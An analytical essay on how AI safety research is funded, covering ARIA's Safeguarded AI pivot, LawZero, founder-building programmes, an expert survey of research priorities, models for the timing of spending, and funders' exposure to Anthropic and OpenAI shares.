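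Under worldview diversification, a funder divides its budget among different outlooks and spends each share on what seems best from that outlook. Coefficient does this on a large scale by funding global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety. One of its AI teams plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others hedge across possible timelines.

A hypothetical funder thinks there is a 60% chance that such AI will arrive soon. The table shows the good done per $1 million.

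| Work | If AI arrives soon | If it arrives late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent safeguards | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Training new researchers | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Shared testing tools | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

A funder choosing between urgent safeguards and training would put everything into safeguards if it cared only about the average good done. Spending 60% on safeguards and 40% on training lowers the average to 5.9 but, if AI arrives late, raises the good done from 2 to 5.2. Splitting the money lowers the average by less, or not at all, if each extra dollar spent on either kind of work does less good than the last.

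The last row shows the typical failure. Shared testing tools have the highest average, but supporters of either outlook would spend their own budget on something else. Teams with guaranteed shares may also keep spending after their best opportunities have run out.

### Programmes built around one thesis

ARIA, the British research agency, built its Safeguarded AI programme around a single technical thesis. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its safety. The main tool is formal verification, proving that a system meets a written specification in every case the specification covers, whereas ordinary tests cover only the cases someone tries.

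Funding research under a single thesis works well when the parts are of little use alone. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, describes a common mathematical language for modelling systems, software for storing and checking proofs, and ways for people to review the results. Separate panels might have funded one of these parts and rejected the others.

When funding built around a single thesis fails, it is typically because the thesis has gone out of date, which undermines every project at once. Two of ARIA's founding assumptions weakened within two years, as AI improved faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

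ARIA had earmarked £18 million for adapting AI models to this kind of work, but cancelled the competition for the money. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) had set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for teams that would work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, recalls telling two colleagues shortly before the deadline that he would probably select nobody, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. One colleague suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

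ARIA moved the £18 million to its proof tools. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, which could help protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet.

The late cancellation probably wasted some applicants' work, but that loss was small compared with spending £18 million on something companies were likely to produce anyway. A narrow programme is much less risky if its managers can abandon a failing part this quickly. However, the people who judged that the plan needed changing also ran it, and they had little reason to ask whether the money would do more good outside the programme.

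Every part of the new plan still assumes that the specification is right. A proof is only as useful as its specification, so a verified controller can do harm that its designers forgot to rule out. Ammann recognises this problem, and part of the programme funds ways for people to check specifications and the assumptions around them.

Canada and Germany are backing a single approach with much more money. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the funding, in Canadian dollars, will help the nonprofit develop "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor and restrain AI agents. The sum is roughly six times what the Alignment Project divided among its 60 projects. LawZero can buy computing power and build a complete system, which none of the 60 could do with a typical grant. But most of the C$300 million will have bought little protection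 if a system with little agency of its own can't reliably judge what other agents will do.

### Funding people and founding organisations

ARIA's experience also supports funding people, since a good researcher can change plans when the evidence changes. GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million* (2026) announced a fund that adapts its support to each recipient, from a first grant for research or computing time to several years of help building an organisation. According to Manifund, applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to respond within 21 days.

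The money will last three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. This model works best early in a career or an organisation's life, when there is no record of results and any detailed plan will soon be out of date. The GTR Foundation's early support for the evaluator Apollo Research is an encouraging example, but the foundation chose which grantees to name and did not publish a failure rate in its announcement.

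People-based funding often fails by favouring applicants who resemble those the funder already admires. It also leaves the balance between approaches to chance. If 20 talented researchers all move into the same fashionable subject, the portfolio may be poor even though each grant was a good choice. A foundation can reduce this risk by checking which subjects its grantees work on and looking for people who work on the missing subjects.

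Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* starts from gaps in the field, seeking founders to work on "critical, basic problems that no one owns". It compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators. Coefficient has published a list of organisations it would like to exist and pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders.

The case for this model is strongest when existing groups ignore a task because it lies outside their missions. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that organisations are scarcer than money, because donors can spend more only if somebody can hire staff and run projects. Halcyon Futures, another funder that starts organisations, has launched 30 and says they have raised $500 million in further funding. That funding shows that other funders liked the new organisations, but not that the organisations' work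 reduced risk.

Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million at the next, and up to $200 million or more at the growth stage. With the $160 million that Resolution received, Coefficient could give 20 new groups $1 million each, then four of them another $10 million each, and then the best one another $100 million. Paying in stages lets a funder see which founders can deliver before it has spent most of the money. But an established scientist may refuse to leave a secure job for a $1 million trial.

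New organisations can also weaken existing ones. Coefficient thinks many staff at frontier developers could do more good by starting their own projects, but each founder who leaves a company's safety team creates a gap there. An organisation may also outlive the problem it was founded to solve, because its staff and donors don't want to close it.

### What researchers say they would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. Most of the 515 researchers invited had written important papers in these areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, rating an average of about five areas each.

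Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

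| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
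| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

Nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. Research on how multiple AI agents interact also ranked high, while traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom. One respondent warned that the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, could also help developers make models more powerful.

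The exact order of the ranking means little. If one of the three people who rated forecasting had given it 4 for importance instead of 5, it would have fallen to third place. If two had done so, it would have been sixth. The result for hidden abilities is more reliable because 16 people rated that area. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas that had too few ratings, so an area's absence from the ranking doesn't mean experts think it unimportant. Two of the published top 15 scored below the survey's minimum of 4 for tractability.

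More seriously, specialists mostly rated their own fields, so a high score may reflect enthusiasm for a subject as much as its merit, and few respondents compared the same areas. Asking everyone to divide an imaginary $100 million among the survey's 20 broad categories would have forced them to make the trade-offs that funders face.

Respondents rated several kinds of security work as important but hard to advance with $10 million. Access control scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Protecting a model's learned parameters and securing its software and hardware supply chain showed similar gaps. The tractability scores apply only to $10 million in funding, so these areas could still be excellent uses of $100 million. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes of two to five years for them.

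*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists priorities gathered through discussion. A planning committee of eight drafted the document from earlier research agendas, then revised it using comments from more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The participants met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University, and staff of several government AI institutes.

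The document divides technical safety research into three parts:

- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm would be.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it meets the specification.
- Control means monitoring systems after they are built and intervening when necessary. It includes research on making society more resilient.

Song and colleagues left out policy research and did not rank the topics. A text that so many rivals can accept is likely to keep most people's favourite subjects and avoid hard choices. It can therefore help a funder notice missing subjects, but it is little help in deciding how much money each subject should get.

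The document's more distinctive point is that competitors have reason to share some work. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety information, and Song and colleagues think AI developers could also cooperate on risk thresholds and some verification methods. Funders looking for projects that both Chinese and American researchers could support might start with those two areas.

### Stated priorities and actual spending

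No major funder seems to publish its spending under either scheme, but a few of the largest recent commitments allow a rough comparison.

| Part of the *Singapore Consensus* | Large commitments | Standing in the 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | METR, about $71m; Epoch AI, $68m | Most of the top areas |
| Development | LawZero, C$300m; Resolution, $160m | A few of the top 15, and others rated important but hard |
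| Control | Redwood Research, more than $70m | Monitoring agents fourth, controlling untrusted models fifteenth |

LawZero also belongs partly under control because its system would monitor other AI systems. The table covers only five organisations, so it can't show how the whole field divides its money.

In these examples, most of the money goes to development, while the survey's respondents favoured risk assessment. Much of this difference probably arises because respondents were answering a question about $10 million. Giving that amount to each of the top 15 areas would cost $150 million, less than Resolution's grant alone. The survey therefore doesn't show that funders were wrong to spend heavily on development.

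In a 2025 survey, O'Brien and colleagues judged that evaluations of dangerous capabilities received too little money for their importance. The commitments to METR and Epoch suggest that funders have since moved in the direction the survey recommended, though nothing shows that the survey caused this.

The mismatch in security engineering is more worrying. Experts rated it as important and expensive, but none of the five large commitments is mainly for it. Developers have reason to protect models that were so expensive to build, and what they spend on security is mostly secret. But they would suffer only part of the harm if someone stole a model and used it against others, so they will probably spend too little. SFF's planned inspection prize would help find weaknesses, but it is much smaller than the programmes O'Brien and colleagues have in mind.

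Companies also influence priorities through their own research, which Strauss and colleagues found increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities in the study. The shortage of research on medical, financial and similar harms matters less to a funder focused on catastrophes, because many of those harms would fall below the survey's threshold.

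### Who should set the priorities

Donors have a strong claim to decide how to spend their own money. Their freedom also helps the field, because different donors can back ideas that a committee would reject. This benefit is small when one donor provides most of the money or when donors all follow the same advisers. Many governments subsidise donations through tax relief, which gives the public some stake in how the money is used.

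Scientists are better placed to judge which methods could work, but they have no special authority over how to weigh a small risk of catastrophe against a common but lesser harm. They also have a stake in the answer, since priorities determine whose work gets funded. A group of experts can also be narrow. Of the 43 respondents to the 2025 survey who described their background, only one worked mainly for a government, and 7% named public policy or governance as their main field.

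The people who would suffer from an AI disaster have the best claim to say which risks are acceptable, and elected governments are the usual way to represent them. But governments also have other aims. Canada's AI minister praised LawZero's work partly because it would strengthen the country's own AI capacity. Public bodies don't always involve the public, either. A handful of ARIA's staff cancelled its competition in a few conversations, and the agency explained why afterwards. A long consultation would have given more people a say, but the programme might have spent much of the £18 million in the meantime.

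These claims conflict less if each group decides the part it knows best. A public body could say which harms matter most and how much risk is tolerable, and scientists could estimate which approaches might reduce those risks. Donors could still disagree and fund what the others missed. ARIA's programme includes research on how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks, although that research is meant to help write safety specifications, not set research budgets.

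Even without a formal division of roles, the largest funders could publish how much they spend on each approach and the main assumptions behind it. Critics could then point out a neglected subject or a shared weakness while funders could still move the money.

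## When to spend, and dependence on AI company shares

A funder that has chosen which approaches to support still has to decide how much to spend this year. Money it holds back can earn a return and pay for more research later, but does nothing for safety if advanced AI arrives before the funder spends it.

### What waiting gains and loses

An investment of $1 million that earns 7% a year after inflation grows to about $1.4 million in five years. If advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived after five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The expected sum still useful by then is $1.4 million × 0.59, or about $0.83 million, which is less than the original $1 million. At that level of risk, waiting would increase the expected useful sum only if the return exceeded about 11% a year.

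The limited supply of capable researchers is a reason to spend more slowly. If the good done in a year rises with the square root of that year's spending in millions, $100 million spent in one year does 10 units of good, while $50 million in each of two years does about 14. A growing field can also use more money later. But early grants pay to train many of the later researchers, so waiting may stop the field from growing.

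Slow research has to start early. If a method takes four years to develop and AI arrives in six, only grants made in the first two years can fund it in time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that building an AI safety community in China is worth more if AI arrives late, while detailed plans using existing techniques are worth most if it arrives soon. It also argues that delaying some work for the long run has drawbacks.

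### The Cook and Corlouer model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines these considerations in one model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, which starts at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest grows. Cook and Corlouer guessed that this growth, which includes new donors, would start at 20% a year and fall to 8.5% over ten years.

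Research and influence build up over time, though each extra dollar spent in a year buys less of them, and influence gets more expensive as competition grows. Together they determine how prepared the world is, M(t), if AGI arrives in year t. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

∫ p(t) · S(M(t)) · D(t) dt.

Here p(t) is the probability of AGI arriving at time t, and S is the chance that it then goes well. D(t) discounts for other catastrophes that would make the work useless, at 2% a year in the standard case. S rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, a moderate amount achieves a lot, and the gains then level off.

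The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The dates are medians. Two of the hard cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for them in different passages.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
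| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

All of these rates are higher than what Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending in 2022, which was at most 3%. But the best rate depends heavily on when AGI arrives, especially when the problem is hard. The funder has no later chance to spend if AGI is near, but if it is far off, the funder should save until it can afford to spend enough at once to reach the steep part of the curve.

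Choosing the wrong schedule does less harm than the spread of rates suggests. The best schedule usually does 5% to 15% better than spending only each year's growth. It does 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year in the case with medium difficulty and a 2030 date, but less than 2% better in the hard case with a 2050 date.

With ten times the starting money, the model's recommended spending rate is much higher, and its measure of success rises from 0.32 to 0.67. Slower growth lowers the recommended rate. The model assumes smooth growth, without crashes, and Cook and Corlouer admit that it poorly handles research that others pay for.

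In the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a reader objected that a 2% discount was far too high for catastrophes unrelated to AI, and found it odd that spending peaks after the most likely date for AGI to arrive. That can happen when the money grows faster than the chance of arrival falls, so a funder who doubts the growth assumption should also doubt the late peak.

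In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is close. Its creator says the model is wrong, though perhaps still useful. Shorter timelines favour faster spending in both models, but the recommended rates differ by a factor of up to seven.

Forecasts from 2026 support different spending rates. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032, about six years away. Cook and Corlouer's shortest case was eight years away when they published it, so this forecast would probably favour spending a quarter to a third of the money each year, or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. That is 24 years away, between Cook and Corlouer's middle and long cases, and suggests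 spending roughly 5% to 18% a year. The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The Institute required AI to beat a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Funders may lack the staff to spend at the higher rates. If a tenth of the Anthropic founders' $112 billion pledge went to AI safety, spending a quarter of that each year would mean granting $2.8 billion. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Coefficient Giving expected one new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. At $30 million each, granting $2.8 billion would take about 93 grantmakers, more than Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 worldwide.

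### Pledged, approved and paid

Much of the money that funders hope to spend is still in AI company shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a prediction by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. His prediction depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market, and so far only Anthropic has.

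AI Coachella Valley (2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about 26% of the company, or $220 billion at the price investors paid in March. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and employees, based on a price of about $95 a share. Anthropic promised to match shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one, and those pledged by newer employees one to one.

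| Source | Shares held or pledged | Committed or approved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about $220bn | over $750m | nearly $200m |
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112bn at the offer price | no published total | no published total |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | about $80bn | $200m | no published total |
| Anthropic's employees, with company match | about $76bn | over 550m shares reserved for the match | no published total |

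These sums cover all causes. The Public Benefit Fund's $200 million, for instance, is for studying AI's effects on workers. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments by late September. Manifund notes that the foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements, not cash. The foundation has paid out less than 0.1% of the value of its stake.

### After the Anthropic listing

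The listing gave the Anthropic pledges a market price, which moved a lot in the first week. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. By 25 November they had fallen to $82.79, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion at the opening price and about $112 billion six days later. An outside estimate had put it at $37.8 billion in January, when the founders announced it.

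Anthropic's founders together sold $1.96 billion of shares in the offering. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold about 1.4% of his holdings, going by the figures in Nairametrics' *Anthropic stock falls below $83 IPO price days after record debut* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* says the founders cannot sell most of their remaining shares for 365 days. They therefore probably can't turn most of their pledge into cash before November 2027.

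Employees could sell sooner, up to 10% of their shares from the first day, and smaller shareholders can start selling more on 15 December. The German report *Anthropic Aktie* puts the largest release at about 3 billion shares, no later than 17 May 2027. That is three times the number sold in the offering, so the price could fall just as many donors become free to give.

The Public Benefit Fund's exposure to Anthropic's shares can increase as their price rises. Its 5% stake may grow by 2 percentage points each time the company's valuation rises by another half of its listing value. If the shares reached $124.50, the fund would hold 7% of a company worth 50% more, so its stake would be worth roughly twice as much and it would lose more if the price then fell.

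Early investors, whose wealth supports SFF and Coefficient Giving, are also exposed to a fall in the share price. The first investors in 2021 paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share, about one three-hundredth of the current price. They would keep some of this wealth after almost any fall, but a funder that had planned to spend the current value would still have to cut its grants.

### If the shares fall

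A $1 billion fund with 80% of its money in AI shares has $800 million in shares and $200 million in safer assets. If the shares fall by 80%, to $160 million, the fund has $360 million left, a loss of 64%. If it had planned to spend $200 million a year for five years, it could keep that up for less than two years.

Some donors see a reason to accept this risk. AI shares should rise if AI advances quickly, when safety research is most urgent, and fall if AI stalls and the danger recedes. Suppose the shares are equally likely to rise or fall by 80%, and a dollar spent on safety research does 3 units of good after a rise but 1 after a fall. A dollar invested in AI shares then does 5.4 units of good after a rise and 0.2 after a fall, an average of 2.8, while a dollar kept in cash averages 2.

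The advantage disappears if a fall in the shares doesn't make AI safer. If a dollar does 3 units of good in both cases, shares and cash both average 3, and any diminishing returns to spending make cash the better choice. The shares could easily fall without AI becoming safer. Anthropic has contracts worth about $900 billion, mostly for computing, and an investor panic over such costs would not make existing models harmless. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* also mentions the worry that open-source companies could undercut Anthropic with cheaper AI tools. That could cut the share price while putting powerful AI in more hands.

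Even if AI stalled, researchers would still lose their jobs. An institute that lost 64% of its income could keep only about 36% of its staff, and many of the rest would move to other fields. A stall would also give slow research time to produce results. If progress resumed three years later, funders would have to rebuild teams they could have kept together.

### The collapse of FTX

AI safety researchers have already been through one such loss. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes. On 24 October, 18 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Cook and Corlouer named the fund's parent, the FTX Foundation, as one of two examples of philanthropies with a crucial role in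 reducing AI risk.

The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. No reliable public total exists for how much of the $160 million had reached grantees. Some grantees had made plans that relied on money they never received. Others had received their grants but faced claims from the bankruptcy estate to recover money for FTX's customers and other creditors. The charity group Effective Ventures, which then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay everything it had received from FTX in 2022, about $26.8 million.

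*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates the loss to AI safety at roughly $32 million a year. Other totals in the essay are unreliable, but if this one is right, the annual loss was about 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave for AI safety in 2023.

Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding, and SFF offered its Speculation Grants as a fast alternative. Neither promised to cover every lost grant. Open Philanthropy's main donors had also lost wealth, because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell about 64% during 2022. The shares recovered by the end of 2023, so donors who hadn't needed to sell in the meantime lost little.

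An ordinary fall in Anthropic's shares would be less damaging than FTX's collapse in one respect, since grantees wouldn't normally have to return money they had already received. But replacement funding would be harder to find. In 2022 the other large funders didn't depend on FTX, whereas Tallinn, Moskovitz and the OpenAI Foundation all have wealth tied to AI companies. The head of an animal welfare charity told the Associated Press, in a story republished by KSL, that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having several funders gives little protection if the same fall in share prices hits them all.

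### Protection against a crash

Reserves give a research group time to find another funder. Redwood Research, which funded itself from savings in 2024, saw its assets fall from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, but the remainder was enough for about two more years at the same rate. Reserves protect a group only if they are in cash or other safe assets, and they tie up money that could have paid for research.

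A multi-year grant gives the same protection only if the funder pays in advance. Coefficient Giving made BlueDot Impact a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. If the money is paid in equal yearly parts, BlueDot has about $8.5 million after the first payment and a promise of $17.1 million. Paying everything at once removes the risk that later payments don't arrive, but makes it harder for the funder to stop a failing project in the way ARIA did when it cancelled an £18 million competition. The funder could instead put the full sum in a separate account and release it as the work progresses.

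Selling shares early protects all of a funder's grantees at once. The $1 billion fund could keep two years of planned grants, $400 million, in safe assets and leave $600 million in AI shares. If those shares fell 80%, it would have $520 million instead of $360 million, and could pay for both years without selling shares at the low price. It would also keep most of its gains if AI advanced quickly.

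A funder who sells shares gives up any later growth. An investor who sold Anthropic shares at the early-summer price of $58.90 missed a rise of about 41% by late November. Some donors can't sell yet because of the lock-up, and others may not want to give up their votes. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Public Benefit Fund's shares carry no votes while it holds them, so it has no votes to lose by selling.

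Public funding doesn't depend directly on AI share prices, and a government can keep paying researchers through a crash. But a crash would cut tax revenue, and governments can change priorities even when markets are doing well. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on national security and competitiveness. A research group whose support depended on the institute's earlier priorities could have lost that support while AI shares were rising. Groups with both public and private money are safer if they could survive losing either source.
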